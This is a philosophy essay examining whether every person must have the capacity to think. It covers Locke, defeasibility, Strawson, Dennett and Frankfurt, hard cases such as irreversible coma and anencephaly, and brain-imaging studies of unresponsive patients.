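# Must a Person Be Able to Think?

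## What the claim says and what could count against it

Philosophers use "person" for beings with a certain kind of mental life, and they disagree about whether every human being is a person and whether every person has to be human. They have agreed much more that a person is something that can think, an idea included in most accounts of persons since the seventeenth century. Because this idea is usually part of the definition from which arguments start, more people have relied on it than have argued for it. Whether it is a necessary truth is a separate question from whether any reason could ever oblige someone to give it up, though the two are easy to confuse.

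### Locke's definition

Most later writers start from the English philosopher John Locke. In *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding*, he defines a person as "a thinking intelligent being, that has reason and reflection" and can consider itself the same thinking thing at different times and places. He wanted to know what makes someone the same person from one year to the next, and thought he first had to define "person".

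Locke spends much of his chapter distinguishing "person" from "man", by which he meant an animal of a certain shape. He thought that a creature with a human body and no more reason than a cat would still be a man, though a dull one, and that a parrot that could discuss philosophy would just be a very clever parrot. If the soul of a prince moved into the body of a cobbler with all its memories, everybody would see that he was the same person as the prince and answerable for what the prince had done, but hardly anybody would call him the same man. Locke did not much mind what a person was made of. He thought it more probable that consciousness belongs to an immaterial substance, but his account works equally well if it belongs to matter. He did insist that a person must have consciousness, remarking that if something without it could be a person, a carcass could be one too. He took consciousness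 to accompany all thinking.

Being human and having a particular body therefore drop out of the definition early. The claim at issue here keeps the thinking and makes its necessity explicit. Call it the thinking claim:

> Necessarily, every person has the capacity to think.

The claim that a person must be able to think requires less than Locke did. It does not require reason, reflection or awareness of oneself over time, and it leaves open what kind of thinking counts. It also makes the ability to think necessary for being a person but not sufficient, so a dog might think and still not be a person. But the claim goes further than Locke in one way. He reported what he took the word "person" to stand for, whereas the claim rules out persons without this ability in every possible situation, including those nobody has met or imagined.

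### Persons in metaphysics, morality and law

A company is a person in law, and presumably a company cannot think. Whether this counts against the claim depends on which sense of "person" the claim uses. A metaphysical person is a being of a certain mental kind, which is what Locke set out to define. A moral person has a certain moral standing. A legal person has rights and duties in law.

Locke closely connected mind, responsibility and law. He called "person" a forensic term, which concerns responsibility for actions and so belongs only to intelligent agents who are capable of a law and of happiness and misery. In support, he noted that courts do not punish a man when he is mad for what he did when he was sane, which Locke read as treating one man as two persons. But this connection is a thesis that someone could reject. For instance, one can hold that it is possible to wrong a newborn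 baby before deciding anything about what goes on in its mind.

The legal sense of "person" has moved furthest from the metaphysical one. Community Law, a New Zealand legal-information service, notes in *legal personality for maunga awa and other natural features of the land* that a registered company has a legal identity separate from its shareholders, and compares this with the status the country has given some of its mountains (maunga) and rivers (awa). Under the New Zealand Parliament's *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017*, the Whanganui River, together with its tributaries and its physical and metaphysical elements, is a legal person with all the rights, powers, duties and liabilities of one. The river does not exercise any of these itself, so Parliament created an office, Te Pou Tupua, to do so. Two people hold it jointly, one nominated by the iwi (Māori tribes)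 with interests in the river and the other by a minister on behalf of the Crown. They act and speak for the river, perform its landowner functions and answer for its liabilities.

Some people may attribute a mind to the Whanganui. The Act describes the river as a living whole, and Community Law presents such legislation as a way for iwi to protect their ancestors. But the river's legal personhood does not depend on its having a mind, any more than a company's does. The claim that a person must be able to think concerns metaphysical persons, so a company that cannot think is not a counterexample. Legal personhood is also no evidence that a thing can think.

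The thinking claim is substantive even if a metaphysical person is by definition a being of a certain mental kind, because that definition leaves open which kind. A creature that felt warmth, pain and contentment but never had a thought about anything would have a mental life, and the definition alone doesn't settle whether it could be a person. The thinking claim implies that it could not.

### What it takes to have a capacity

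The claim is that a person must have the capacity to think, since a person need not be thinking at every moment. Locke allowed that in sound sleep we have no thoughts at all, or at least none with the consciousness that goes with waking thoughts, and he denied that such gaps bear on personal identity. But "capacity" can mean several things too.

Someone may be thinking now, be able to think at will (a *ready ability*), be able to acquire that ability (a *potential*), or belong to a kind whose members normally have it (a *kind-based capacity*). The same distinctions apply to language. One woman is speaking French now, while her friend is silent but could speak it at will. A third person knows no French but could learn it, and a fourth will never learn any language but belongs to a species whose members normally talk.

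"Capacity" ordinarily means an ability that is ready to use, though that meaning has to be loosened a little to cover people who are asleep. A woman in dreamless sleep cannot decide to think about her tax return, but she can once she wakes, without any learning or repair, so it seems fair to say that she had the ability all along. Potential is a much broader notion and needs a limit. If it only requires that something could in principle come to think after enough rearrangement, then a heap of carbon and water has the potential to think. People who appeal to potential usually mean the development that a thing will undergo by itself, given food and shelter.

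A being can have the ready ability to think without the kind-based capacity, so the four senses don't quite form a scale from strict to lenient with kind-based capacity as the most lenient. Locke's philosophical parrot has the ready ability, since it is thinking now, but it lacks the kind-based capacity because members of its kind normally don't think. A human being who has permanently lost the ability to think still has the kind-based capacity. The kind-based reading of the thinking claim therefore admits some beings that will never think and excludes a possible one that does. The usual reason for preferring this reading is to count infants and coma patients as persons. A defender with that aim would do better to say that a person must either have the ability or belong to a kind whose members normally have it.

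### Two readings of "necessarily"

Every passenger must be travelling, because someone who is not travelling is not a passenger. This necessity comes from the description "passenger", so it does not follow that the man in seat 14 had to travel. He could have stayed at home, and he would still have existed.

The thinking claim is about persons in the way that the first remark is about passengers. Write P for "is a person", T for "can think" and □ for "necessarily":

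> □ ∀x (Px → Tx)

In no possible situation is there a person who cannot think. Philosophers call this the *de dicto* reading, since the necessity governs the whole statement. A different claim, the *de re* reading, attaches the necessity to the individuals themselves:

> □ ∀x (Px → □ (x exists → Tx))

Whatever is a person could not exist at all, at any time, without being able to think.

To see the difference, suppose a disease permanently destroys a woman's ability to think while her body goes on living. The thinking claim, with "capacity" taken as ready ability, implies that whatever is now in the bed is not a person, but leaves open whether the woman still exists. The de re claim implies that she no longer exists, since she was a person and so could not outlast her ability to think. A philosopher who believes that each of us is an animal, and that being a person is a stage in the animal's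 life, as being a teenager is, can accept the thinking claim and reject the de re one.

The de re claim is riskier than the thinking claim. It implies the thinking claim, because anything that is a person in some situation exists in that situation, but the thinking claim does not imply it. A case in which one of us survives the loss of all thought would refute the de re claim. It would refute the thinking claim only if the survivor were still a person, which needs a separate argument.

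Both claims are strict, but a sentence such as "Persons think" need not be. It may be a generic, like "Birds fly", which is true despite penguins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* reports a stronger result from the semanticists Nicholas Asher and Francis Jeffry Pelletier, that a generic can be true even when no member of the kind conforms to it. "Birds fly" would still be true if a freak accident left every surviving bird flightless. A single person unable to think would refute the thinking claim but not "Persons think". The kind-based sense of capacity in effect puts a generic inside the strict claim. Every person must then belong to a kind whose members think, but any number of persons may be unable to think.

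### Why an entailment cannot be defeasible

One proposition entails another when the first cannot be true while the second is false. If the thinking claim is true, "Ann is a person" entails "Ann can think". Adding information about Ann, such as that she is asleep or comes from Mars, does not undo the entailment. Every situation in which Ann is a person from Mars is a situation in which she is a person, and in all of those she can think. In general, if P entails Q, then P together with R entails Q, whatever R may be. Logicians call this property monotonicity. If R is "Ann cannot think", then R and "Ann is a person" cannot both be true.

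A belief or inference is defeasible when new reasons can remove its support. In *Defeasible Reasoning*, John Pollock gives the case of someone who has seen many swans, all white, and concludes that all swans are white. When she sees a black swan in Australia, she has to withdraw the conclusion, but she has no reason to doubt that the earlier swans were white. If her argument had been deductive, she could not reasonably have rejected the conclusion while keeping all of the premises. *Justification and Defeat* draws the same distinction between conclusive reasons, which entail their conclusions, and prima facie reasons, which create only a presumption that further considerations can defeat.

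We can roughly test how someone uses the word "person" by telling him that Ann, whom he took to be a person, cannot think. If he only assumes by default that persons can think, he will still call Ann a person, stop believing that she can think, and make the same assumption about the next person he meets. If he accepts the claim that a person must be able to think, he has to doubt what he was told, stop calling Ann a person, or give up the claim, which is a much larger step than noting an exception.

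So it makes no sense to ask whether the entailment is defeasible. Either it holds, and no further fact about Ann can undo it, or it never held. New reasons can defeat our warrant for believing the thinking claim, which is that the entailment holds. They can also defeat the default inference from "person" to "can think", which someone may draw without believing the thinking claim or even having considered it. Evidence that people drop this inference easily would be evidence about their habits, and would not by itself show that there could be a person who cannot think.

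### Hart's word and Pollock's two kinds of defeater

The philosophical use of "defeasible" goes back to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's 1949 essay "The Ascription of Responsibility and Rights". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology*, Hart took the word from property law, where the holder of a defeasible interest in land can lose it if a stated event occurs, and applied it to contracts. An offer, an acceptance and consideration (something given in exchange) ordinarily make a contract. But the contract may still be void or voidable, for instance because one party committed fraud or lacked legal capacity. A judge decides on the facts the two sides present, and a fact neither side raised might have changed the result.

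Hart's example carries over to persons less directly than one might expect. Fraud can prevent a contract from existing even when the usual ingredients are present, but this does not show that a contract can exist without an offer. A concept can be defeasible in Hart's sense, with an open list of things that may defeat its application, and still have requirements that admit no exceptions. So a philosopher who thinks that no list of conditions guarantees personhood can still accept the thinking claim.

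Besides defeasibility, Hart's essay contained a second idea, that a sentence like "He hit her" mainly ascribes responsibility and does not describe what happened. Peter Geach objected that the same sentence can appear in an "if" clause, where the speaker ascribes nothing to anybody, and that it must mean the same thing there if ordinary arguments are to be valid. Hart accepted the criticism and disowned the essay. Duarte d'Almeida (2016), in *Geach and Ascriptivism*, argues that Hart was wrong to disown it, at least for Geach's reasons. The criticism left the idea of defeasibility largely intact, and Loui (1995), in *Hart's Critics on Defeasible Concepts and Ascriptivism*, writes that readers have always found it the most agreeable part of the paper.

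Geach's objection has some bearing on persons. Someone might propose that calling Ann a person grants her rights without describing her mind. The thinking claim would then be puzzling, since "If Ann is a person, she can think" doesn't grant her any rights. A defender of the proposal would have to explain what "person" means in that sentence, and Duarte d'Almeida's defence of Hart suggests that this may be possible.

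Epistemologists adopted the term in the 1950s and 1960s, beginning with Roderick Chisholm. Chisholm argued that if something looks red to me, I may presume that it is red until I learn that the lighting is red. Pollock then divided defeaters into two kinds. In his example, I conclude from the swans I have observed that all swans are white. Herbert, an ornithologist, then tells me that not all swans are white. His statement is a *rebutting* defeater because it is a reason to think my conclusion is false. Next Simon, who is reliable, tells me that Herbert is incompetent. Simon's statement is an *undercutting* defeater because it is a reason to stop relying on Herbert, but it leaves open whether Herbert is right, since an incompetent ornithologist may be right by accident. Simon's statement defeats Herbert's, so I can again rely on the original argument from observed swans.

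A rebutting defeater for the thinking claim would be a good reason to believe that there could be a person without the capacity to think. A convincing example would be one, and the testimony of people who had studied the matter closely might be another. An undercutting defeater would be a reason to distrust whatever makes the claim seem true. Suppose it seems true because we try and fail to imagine a person who cannot think. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts imagination among the sources of good but defeasible evidence about what is possible. A failure to imagine something is presumably no better as evidence that it is impossible. If we found that we would fail whether or not such persons were possible, that would undercut the argument, but the thinking claim could still be true.

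### A necessary truth can rest on defeasible grounds

A true belief can still be defeated. In a well-known story retold in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man sees Tom Grabit steal a library book. Tom's mother says that Tom was abroad that day and that his identical twin was in the library. She is a compulsive liar, and there is no twin. But if the witness heard her testimony and knew nothing else about her, he would no longer be justified in believing that Tom took the book, even though Tom did.

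Justification for believing a necessary truth can also be defeated. Suppose a student believes a theorem because her lecturer stated it. The theorem is true and could not have been false, but her justification depends on testimony, and she can lose it in either of Pollock's ways. She might hear from a specialist that someone has found a counterexample, or learn that the lecturer was reading from the wrong page of his notes. She would be in a stronger position if she had worked through a proof herself, but a long proof relies on memory of its earlier steps, and memory is defeasible too. The theorem is still necessary, because defeasibility concerns her reasons for believing it, not whether it could have been false.

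"I exist" is the opposite case. It is contingent for everyone who thinks it (or everyone but God, on some views), because their parents might never have met. Yet it is very hard to see what could defeat it, since a reason against it would have to be somebody's reason, and having a reason requires existing. Some philosophers who deny that there are selves would dispute even this, but they have to work much harder than the specialist with the counterexample.

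A defeater could give us reason to stop believing the thinking claim without showing that a person without thought is possible, so the claim could be necessary without being indefeasible. An indefeasible claim has no counterexamples, and no misleading testimony or discovery about the origin of the intuition could make it reasonable to stop believing it. Some philosophers, following W. V. Quine, doubt that any claim meets this standard. "I exist" comes close because doubting it supplies the evidence for it. The thinking claim lacks this protection because it is about every person there could be, and a person who doubts it shows only that one person thinks.

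## The case that nothing could overturn it

Someone who thinks nothing could overturn the claim that a person must be able to think can argue for her view by elimination. People believe many other things about persons that look just as safe, such as that they are human or that they have free will, but most of these beliefs could be overturned by a case that takes only a minute or two to describe. She then asks her opponents to describe a case that would overturn the claim about thinking. If nobody can, she says, this claim must be of a different kind from the others.

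### Seven claims about persons

Suppose the candidates are that persons necessarily are human, were born, are alive, have bodies, have emotions, have free will and can think. To defeat a claim this strict, it is enough to describe a possible person who would be an exception, even if no such person exists.

The claim that persons are human is easily overturned. Daniel Dennett, in *Conditions of Personhood* (1976), says that we treat humanity as the deciding mark only because human beings and persons are, here and now, almost the same group. If visitors from another planet learned our languages and negotiated a treaty with us, hardly anyone would need to check their biology before calling them persons. Dennett adds that a person's dignity does not depend on having been born. For example, readers of Genesis have never thought Adam less of a person for having no mother.

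Being alive does not seem necessary for being a person either. *Sorting Out Aspects of Personhood* allows that a nonliving thing could be a person if it were a sophisticated enough agent or subject, and the visitors might well turn out to be machines. One could object that anything able to negotiate a treaty is alive in some sense, but "alive" would then mean something much closer to having a mind than to feeding and growing.

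It is harder to show that a person need not have a body. Many people pray to a God who they believe has no body, and they address him as a person. They do not seem to be contradicting themselves, whether or not he exists. Some philosophers think they are, so this case is less secure than the case of the visitors.

An official who plans, argues well and keeps her promises, but feels no emotion about any of it, would be odd but still a person. The example works less well if she also has no wants, because someone who wants nothing has no reason to do anything, so it is unclear whether she is still planning or promising.

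The usual threat to free will is a proof of determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. The threat also depends on a second premise, that determinism rules out free will. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt attacked one common reason for accepting this premise, the principle that we are responsible only for what we could have avoided doing. In his cases, as Greenspan describes them, an agent acts for his own reasons, unaware of other causes that would have had the same effect anyway. Someone who accepts both determinism and the second premise will conclude that her husband has no free will, and perhaps blame him less for some things, but she will still consider him a person.

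Suppose a man has lived next door for twenty years, and a scan shows that his skull contains only a radio receiver, through which an operator in another city has chosen his every word. We might say that there was never anybody next door and we had been talking to the operator, or that the neighbour did his thinking in another city. Neither description gives us a person who cannot think. If there was no operator, and the receiver had been turning static into sensible remarks by pure chance, most of us would say that nobody had been there at all. A robot that someone has switched off isn't a counterexample either, since, as *Artificial Intelligence and Personal Identity* points out, it keeps its capacity to think, much as a sleeper does. The most serious candidates are human beings who have never been able to think or no longer can, because many people are sure on other grounds that they are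 persons.

| Every person... | Best imaginable defeater | Result |
|---|---|---|
| is human | An intelligent alien | Falls |
| was born | A being that someone made as an adult | Falls |
| is alive | A thinking machine | Falls, if "alive" means feeding and growing |
| has a body | A god or an angel | Falls, if such a being is conceivable |
| has emotions | A rational agent who feels nothing | Falls, though wants may have to stay |
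| has free will | A proof of determinism and of its incompatibility with free will | Falls |
| can think | A neighbour with nothing going on inside | Stands, unless some human beings who cannot think are persons |

Thinking is the only item on this list that passes the test, but a longer list would include others. "Every person has a point of view" would probably pass, and "every person exists at some time" might too, although nobody would base a theory of persons on it. So passing the test does not make a claim important. The alien, the god and the unfeeling official in the table can all think, and this is a large part of why we call them persons. Thinking seems able to make up for the lack of almost anything else, but this leaves open whether anything could make up for the lack of thinking.

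### Strawson and the subject of experience

If the thinking claim survives, a theory of persons should explain why. P. F. Strawson, an Oxford philosopher, offered one in *Individuals* (1959). He noticed that we say of the same thing both that it weighs eleven stone and that it is worried about its weight. He called descriptions of the first kind M-predicates and descriptions of the second kind, which we apply only to conscious beings, P-predicates. Philosophy Now gives "thinks" as an example of a P-predicate. A person is the type of thing to which both kinds apply. Strawson held that the concept of a person is primitive. *Strawson's Concept of Person* explains that this means we cannot analyse it into something more basic, such as a pure ego with a body attached.

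Strawson's main argument is against Descartes, who thought that a person could be a pure subject of experience without a body. Latta quotes Strawson's summary of the argument in *Strawson's Argument against the Cartesian Thesis*. Strawson holds that you can ascribe experiences to yourself only if you can ascribe them to others, which requires being able to pick the others out. But he argues that you could not pick them out if you could identify them only as subjects of experience.

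The first step is weaker than it looks. Strawson said in a footnote that his point was purely logical. MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.500 Topics in Philosophy of Mind* (2003) takes this to mean that the point is only a truism about all predicates, that someone who applies one to a single thing should be prepared to apply it to others. Snowdon, in *‘Persons’ and Persons*, praises the accuracy of Strawson's description but finds several of the main arguments dubious, as well as the questions that frame them. Even if the argument works, it may only show that we could not have learned to talk about persons if all of them had been bodiless. Once we had learned, we might still be able to extend the idea to an angel.

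Strawson thought that human thinking has a core of concepts that never change in their fundamental character, which would explain why some beliefs about persons seem so fixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peter Frederick Strawson* lists the concept of a person among them, along with body, space, time and causation. If he was right, we should not expect a discovery to remove anything from that concept. But this is a problem for the argument by elimination, because having a body belongs to Strawson's concept of a person just as much as having a mind does. Anyone who uses his theory to defend the verdict in the last row of the table has to withdraw the verdict in the fourth row.

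Strawson's theory also supports only a weaker claim than the claim that a person must be able to think. A creature that feels pain and has a weight satisfies his definition, even if it never has a thought. McDonald reports Frankfurt's complaint that the definition fits nonhuman animals as well as persons. Strawson requires a person to have some mental life, but a further argument is needed to show that this must include thinking.

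### Theories that ask for more

Dennett goes further. He lists six conditions, each of which he thinks necessary on some interpretation:

1. A person is rational.
2. We ascribe mental states to it.
3. We take a certain attitude, or stance, towards it.
4. It can take the same stance in return.
5. It can communicate in words.
6. It is conscious in some special way, such as being conscious of itself.

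If any one of the first three holds, so do the other two. Taking what Dennett calls the intentional stance means explaining and predicting a thing's behaviour by assuming it is rational and ascribing beliefs and desires to it. This is the only good way to play against a strong chess computer. It even works, within narrow limits, for a potted ivy that "wants" to get out of the shade.

The fourth condition requires beliefs and desires about other beliefs and desires. One of Dennett's correspondents had a dog that wanted his chair. She scratched at the front door, and when he got up to let her out, she ran back and took the chair. She seems to have intended him to believe something false. Dennett points out that she may have learned only that scratching makes her owner walk to the door, and she could learn that without having any beliefs about what he believes.

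The fifth condition depends on the fourth. Dennett takes from the philosopher Paul Grice the idea that to tell somebody something, a speaker must intend the hearer to recognise what the speaker is trying to do. A man who leaves out the china his daughter has broken, so that his wife will find it, has not told his wife anything, because his plan works whether or not she recognises what he is trying to do. The sixth condition depends on the fifth because responsible agents must be able to say what they were doing and why, and to argue with themselves about their own desires as they would with someone else.

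Dennett offers these six conditions as conditions of being a moral person, but he thinks a moral person must also be a metaphysical person, and he doubts that the two notions are really separate. On his view, nothing could be a person if the intentional stance failed for it. So even the most basic conditions require thinking, and a being without it would fail all six. This thinking is very minimal, though, if an ivy can have a little of it. Dennett requires episodes of conscious thought only for the sixth condition.

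He also gives only doubtful support to the view that nothing could overturn the claim. He calls the concept of a person "intuitively invulnerable", but he allows that it may be incoherent, or may be a term of honour, like "chic", that we give to those we favour. If the concept were incoherent, there could be no persons, and the claim that a person must be able to think would be true only vacuously, as it is true that every round square is blue. The claim that no person can think would be true in the same way.

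Frankfurt's own account, in "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), requires more than thinking. We want things, and we also have wants about our wants. Someone might want to feel a craving for heroin just to know what it is like, without wanting to act on it. If he wanted the craving to move him to act, he would have a *second-order volition*. Frankfurt considered these volitions "essential to being a person" (quoted by Pomona College). He compares two drug addicts. One hates his addiction and wants a different desire to move him, though it never does. The other has no view about which of his desires should move him. Frankfurt calls the second addict a *wanton* and says he is not a person.

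A wanton can reason well about how to get his drugs, so being able to think is not enough to make someone a person. But it seems necessary, since nobody can want a desire to lead to action without having some thought about that desire. Against Professional Philosophy's *A Theory of Human Dignity, #5* adds a higher grade of person to Frankfurt's theory. Persons of this grade must be able to reason by strict norms, reflect on themselves and act from duty against their own desires. Toddlers do not reach this grade, but the essay still counts them as persons because they can sometimes settle which of their desires to act on, whereas Frankfurt classed young children as wantons.

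Lynne Rudder Baker, in *Persons and Bodies* (2000), holds that the first-person perspective distinguishes persons from other things. In its full form, this is the ability to think of oneself as oneself. A dog can want to go out, but a woman can also wonder whether she will be glad she went. This too is a demanding kind of thinking. Baker also holds that each of us has the perspective essentially and would cease to exist without it, which amounts to a de re claim. Erhart rejects all such views, arguing that "person" does not name the most basic kind of thing we are. Even if that is right, the thinking claim is unaffected, because it leaves open whether a person could stop being one and go on existing.

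Dennett, Frankfurt and Baker disagree about what else a person needs, but each of their theories implies that a person can think. The claim that a person must be able to think is therefore at least as probable as the claim that at least one of the three theories is right. This advantage explains why the claim survives so many disputes about persons. It could still be false if all three theories make the same mistake, which is quite possible because they all start from the mind of a competent adult and generalize from there.

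### Persons as a hinge

In *On Certainty*, Ludwig Wittgenstein suggested a different way for a belief to be immune from doubt. He compared some of our beliefs to the hinges of a door, which must stay fixed for the door to turn. We don't base these beliefs on evidence, because we would already be relying on them when we collected it.

Chappell (2013), in *Knowledge of Persons*, applies this to other people, arguing that we never infer that those around us are persons. A baby is in a relationship with her mother from the start, without first examining her for signs of life, and later becomes a separate individual as a result of that relationship. Chappell quotes Alva Noë, who says that you cannot love and trust somebody while wondering whether she has any thoughts or feelings, just as you cannot dance well while counting the steps. If you ask whether your friend meets the criteria for a person,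 you have already stepped back from the friendship.

A defender of the thinking claim might argue that if we cannot seriously ask whether the people we live with have minds, perhaps "persons can think" is a hinge too. But Chappell draws nearly the opposite conclusion. On her account, the fixed point is that these others are persons, and we usually accept them as persons because they are human. We hope to see rationality, emotion and speech in them, and we try to bring these out. Chappell thinks these are ideals for persons that philosophers have mistaken for requirements for being one. Denying that a disabled human being is a person because she lacks them would be a serious moral error. On this account, our acceptance of her as a person is secure, so we have to give up the thinking claim.

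A hinge is also the wrong kind of thing to support a necessary truth. Chappell aims to describe what persons are in our common life, and is sceptical that they are anything "in themselves" apart from that. The resulting certainty is part of how we live with others, and we can infer little from it about what persons could be like in situations nobody has met. It may still be more than a fact about human psychology. Sparrow, in *Can machines be people*, argues that whether we could recognise a machine as a person depends on the proper conditions for applying our concepts, and allows that people's actual responses to clever machines might differ from the responses they should have. But we would have to establish what those conditions are, and Chappell and Dennett disagree about them.

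### What a failure of imagination is worth

So far, the argument by elimination has shown only that nobody has thought of an exception that everybody accepts. That may just be because we are bad at thinking of exceptions. But we did find them for the other six rows of the table, so our failure to find an accepted one here is some reason to think there isn't one. It would be no reason if we had never found an exception for any row.

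A search for exceptions can miss some that exist, so the defender needs to explain why this search was bound to fail. She can argue that to accept an exception, we would need grounds for calling something a person and grounds for saying that it cannot think. On this view, we call things persons because of what they say, plan and understand, which are also grounds for saying that they can think. Evidence that something is a person would therefore count against the claim that it cannot think, and vice versa, so no evidence could support both.

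I think this would be the best argument for the claim if its premise about our grounds were true in general. The premise is true of aliens and gods, whom we could know only by what they did. It is much less plausible for a newborn daughter. Her parents call her a person before she has planned or understood anything, and if asked why, they would probably talk about whose child she is. A defender can reply that these are bad grounds, but needs a reason other than the claim that a person must be able to think, since using that claim here would be circular.

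A claim can have no exceptions and still be defeasible, because the testimony of people who have studied it can be a reason to doubt it. Chappell, for example, has studied the thinking claim and rejects it. One person's dissent is only a weak reason for doubt, and a defender might reply that Chappell is talking about moral persons. But the defender would then be answering a reason against her belief, which she would never have to do if the belief were indefeasible.

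### Safe by definition

Anyone can protect a claim about persons from counterexamples by defining "person" to fit it. If someone decides to use "person" only for human beings, the visitors from another planet are no longer an exception, but he has learned nothing about them. The claim that a person must be able to think may be secure for the same reason, because philosophers since Locke have included thinking in the definition. Teaching notes from MIT OpenCourseWare make a similar objection to Frankfurt. They call his exclusion of wantons "a bit stipulative", since we would surely say that an adult human being of that kind was still a person.

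McGinn takes a harsher view in *The Concept of a Person*. He thinks that the concept, as philosophers use it, picks out no natural kind, raises unanswerable questions, and should be abandoned except in a very restricted setting. This seems too quick as an objection to the claim that a person must be able to think. Passengers are not a natural kind either, but it is still true, and sometimes useful to know, that a passenger must be travelling.

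The defender's better reply is that she is describing a concept people already have, as Strawson was. The table contains some of her evidence, since readers who have never seen a definition of "person" will mostly agree about the alien. This reply answers the charge of triviality, but it also means that her claim could be overturned, because further facts about how people use the concept could show that her description is wrong. The claim is impossible to overturn only if she stipulates the definition, and then we couldn't use it to decide whether we owe anything to a being that doesn't meet it.

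Strawson's account of entailment provides a way to test whether being a person entails being able to think. He explained "P entails Q" by saying that "P and not Q" is self-contradictory, and he thought that someone who contradicts himself says nothing, because he takes back what he has just said. If the entailment holds, someone who says "She is a person, but she cannot think" should be saying nothing. Yet a woman at her mother's hospital bed may say this, and her family will understand her and may argue about whether she is right. Perhaps she means that her mother still has a person's rights, or that her mother still belongs to a species whose members think, and her family could ask her which.

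## Human beings who cannot think

The daughter at the hospital bed is talking about a human being she has known all her life. The claim that a person must be able to think is harder to defend in cases like hers than in cases about aliens or radio receivers, because most people are already sure that the human beings around them are persons. If some of those human beings cannot think, either the claim is false or most people are wrong to count them as persons.

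### Six cases

Dreamless sleep is the easiest case. *Being a Person*, an opinion piece in the American religious magazine *First Things*, objects that philosophers who make rationality or consciousness the test of personhood would fail it themselves whenever they slept deeply. They may reply that they will pass again on waking, but the piece answers that only what they are right now should matter. This objection works against someone who requires a person to be thinking at every moment, but not against the claim that a person must be able to think, since a sleeper keeps his ready ability to do so.

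It seems more natural to say that a general anaesthetic blocks a patient's ability to think than that it takes the ability away and gives it back later. She will not have to learn or grow anything before she can think again, just as someone in handcuffs cannot wave but has not forgotten how. One might still say that she loses the ability, because a shout will wake a sleeper but not her.

It is less clear whether a newborn can think. She is awake, she can feel, and she turns towards her mother's voice. If thinking requires concepts, she probably can't think yet, though she has the potential to and belongs to a kind that can. If recognising a voice and expecting something from it is enough, she may already be able to think. Peter Singer's *Practical Ethics* describes infants as sentient but neither rational nor self-conscious. That description is compatible with either answer, because a being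 might have simple thoughts without having any about itself.

A patient in irreversible coma has neither the ready ability to think nor the potential to do so. But he could once think, and McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, mentions this as one way in which such patients differ from animals. None of the four senses of "capacity" includes this past ability. A defender could weaken her claim to say that every person can think or once could, which would cover this patient.

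Human beings with profound cognitive disabilities seem to be among the harder cases for the claim that a person must be able to think, but this depends on how much thinking requires. McMahan's *Radical Cognitive Limitation* discusses human beings whose psychological capacities and potential are, from birth, comparable to or lower than those of chimpanzees. He also says that a normal adult chimpanzee has some capacity to reason about means and ends. A human being at the chimpanzee's level can therefore think, in an undemanding sense, and is not an exception to the claim, though she would be an exception to Locke's definition, which also requires reflection.

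Whether anyone falls well below that level is disputed. The philosopher Eva Feder Kittay, whose daughter Sesha has severe cognitive disabilities, doubts that we can say with certainty that any human being has the cognitive capacities of an animal. McMahan replies that the brain develops gradually. A conscious fetus of seven months cannot reason, understand words or take part in social life, and a genetic defect or an injury could permanently stop its development at that stage. This makes it likely that such people exist, but it doesn't tell us who they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* warns that even direct assessments may miss unusual forms of thinking, especially nonverbal ones, so it treats the group as one that philosophers stipulate rather than one that clinicians have identified.

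The last case is a child born with anencephaly, without most of her brain. In *Killing Babies Isn't Always Wrong*, Singer says that these babies have some brainstem function and can live for months or, in rare cases, years, but can never become conscious. If so, such a child has no ready ability to think, has no potential to do so, and never could in the past. She has only the capacity of her kind. Singer includes babies whose skulls are intact but filled with fluid, a condition usually called hydranencephaly, and he may be too confident about them. In 1999 the neurologist Alan Shewmon and colleagues described four children who had almost no cerebral cortex but could tell familiar people from strangers and had favourite music.

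| | Thinking now | Ready ability | Potential | Kind-based capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamless sleeper | No | Yes | Already realised | Yes |
| Patient under anaesthetic | Normally not | Yes, but blocked | Already realised | Yes |
| Newborn | Doubtful | Doubtful | Yes | Yes |
| Patient in irreversible coma | No | No | No | Yes |
| Person with profound cognitive disability | Usually, in simple ways | Usually, for simple thinking | Varies | Yes |
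| Child with anencephaly | No | No | No | Yes |

### Patients who could think all along

The table depends on our knowing who can think. Doctors usually judge this by asking a patient to do something, such as squeeze a hand, but a patient who can think may be unable to move.

In 2006 the neuroscientist Adrian Owen and colleagues scanned the brain of a 23-year-old woman. She had been in a road accident five months earlier and met the criteria for a vegetative state, in which patients are awake at times but show no awareness. The researchers asked her to imagine playing tennis, and an area involved in planning movement became active. When they asked her to imagine walking through the rooms of her house, areas involved in navigation became active instead. Healthy volunteers showed the same patterns. Critics suggested that the word "tennis" might have triggered an automatic reaction, but her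 responses lasted for the half-minute of each task, which seems too long for a reflex to a single word.

In 2010 Martin Monti and colleagues tried the same tasks with 54 patients in vegetative or minimally conscious states, and five produced the right brain activity. One of the five then used the tasks to answer questions about his family, imagining tennis for "yes" and his house for "no". He answered five of the six questions correctly, and the researchers detected no response to the sixth. It is hard to see how he could have done this without understanding the questions and remembering the answers.

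The largest study so far, published in 2024 by Yelena Bodien and colleagues, combined data from 353 adults with disorders of consciousness at six centres in several countries. The centres tested each patient at the bedside and with functional MRI, EEG (which records electrical activity through the scalp) or both, repeatedly asking them to do something like imagine opening and closing a hand. Of the 241 patients who did not visibly respond to commands, 60, or 25 per cent, responded to them with brain activity detected by functional MRI or EEG. Researchers call this condition cognitive motor dissociation.

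The researchers also tested 112 patients who could visibly follow commands, and only 43 of them, or 38 per cent, passed the brain tests. The others may have been asleep or confused, or have moved too much for a clear recording. Failing the tests is therefore weak evidence that someone cannot think, though passing them is good evidence that he can. The true rate among the 241 could well be higher than a quarter, but we should be careful about extending it to unresponsive patients in general. Harvard Gazette's *International study detects consciousness in unresponsive patients* (2024) notes that many participants enrolled because their families had heard about the study and contacted the researchers.

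These patients could think all along, so they are not exceptions to the thinking claim. They show how easily someone might mistake a person who cannot show that he is thinking for one who cannot think. This partly undercuts any counterexample that relies on a patient's silence. It applies much less to anencephaly in the strict sense, where doctors infer the inability to think from the missing brain.

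### From moral status to personhood

Suppose that some human beings really cannot think. There is then a short argument against the thinking claim:

1. Every human being has full moral status.
2. Anything with full moral status is a person.
3. Some human beings cannot think.
4. So some persons cannot think.

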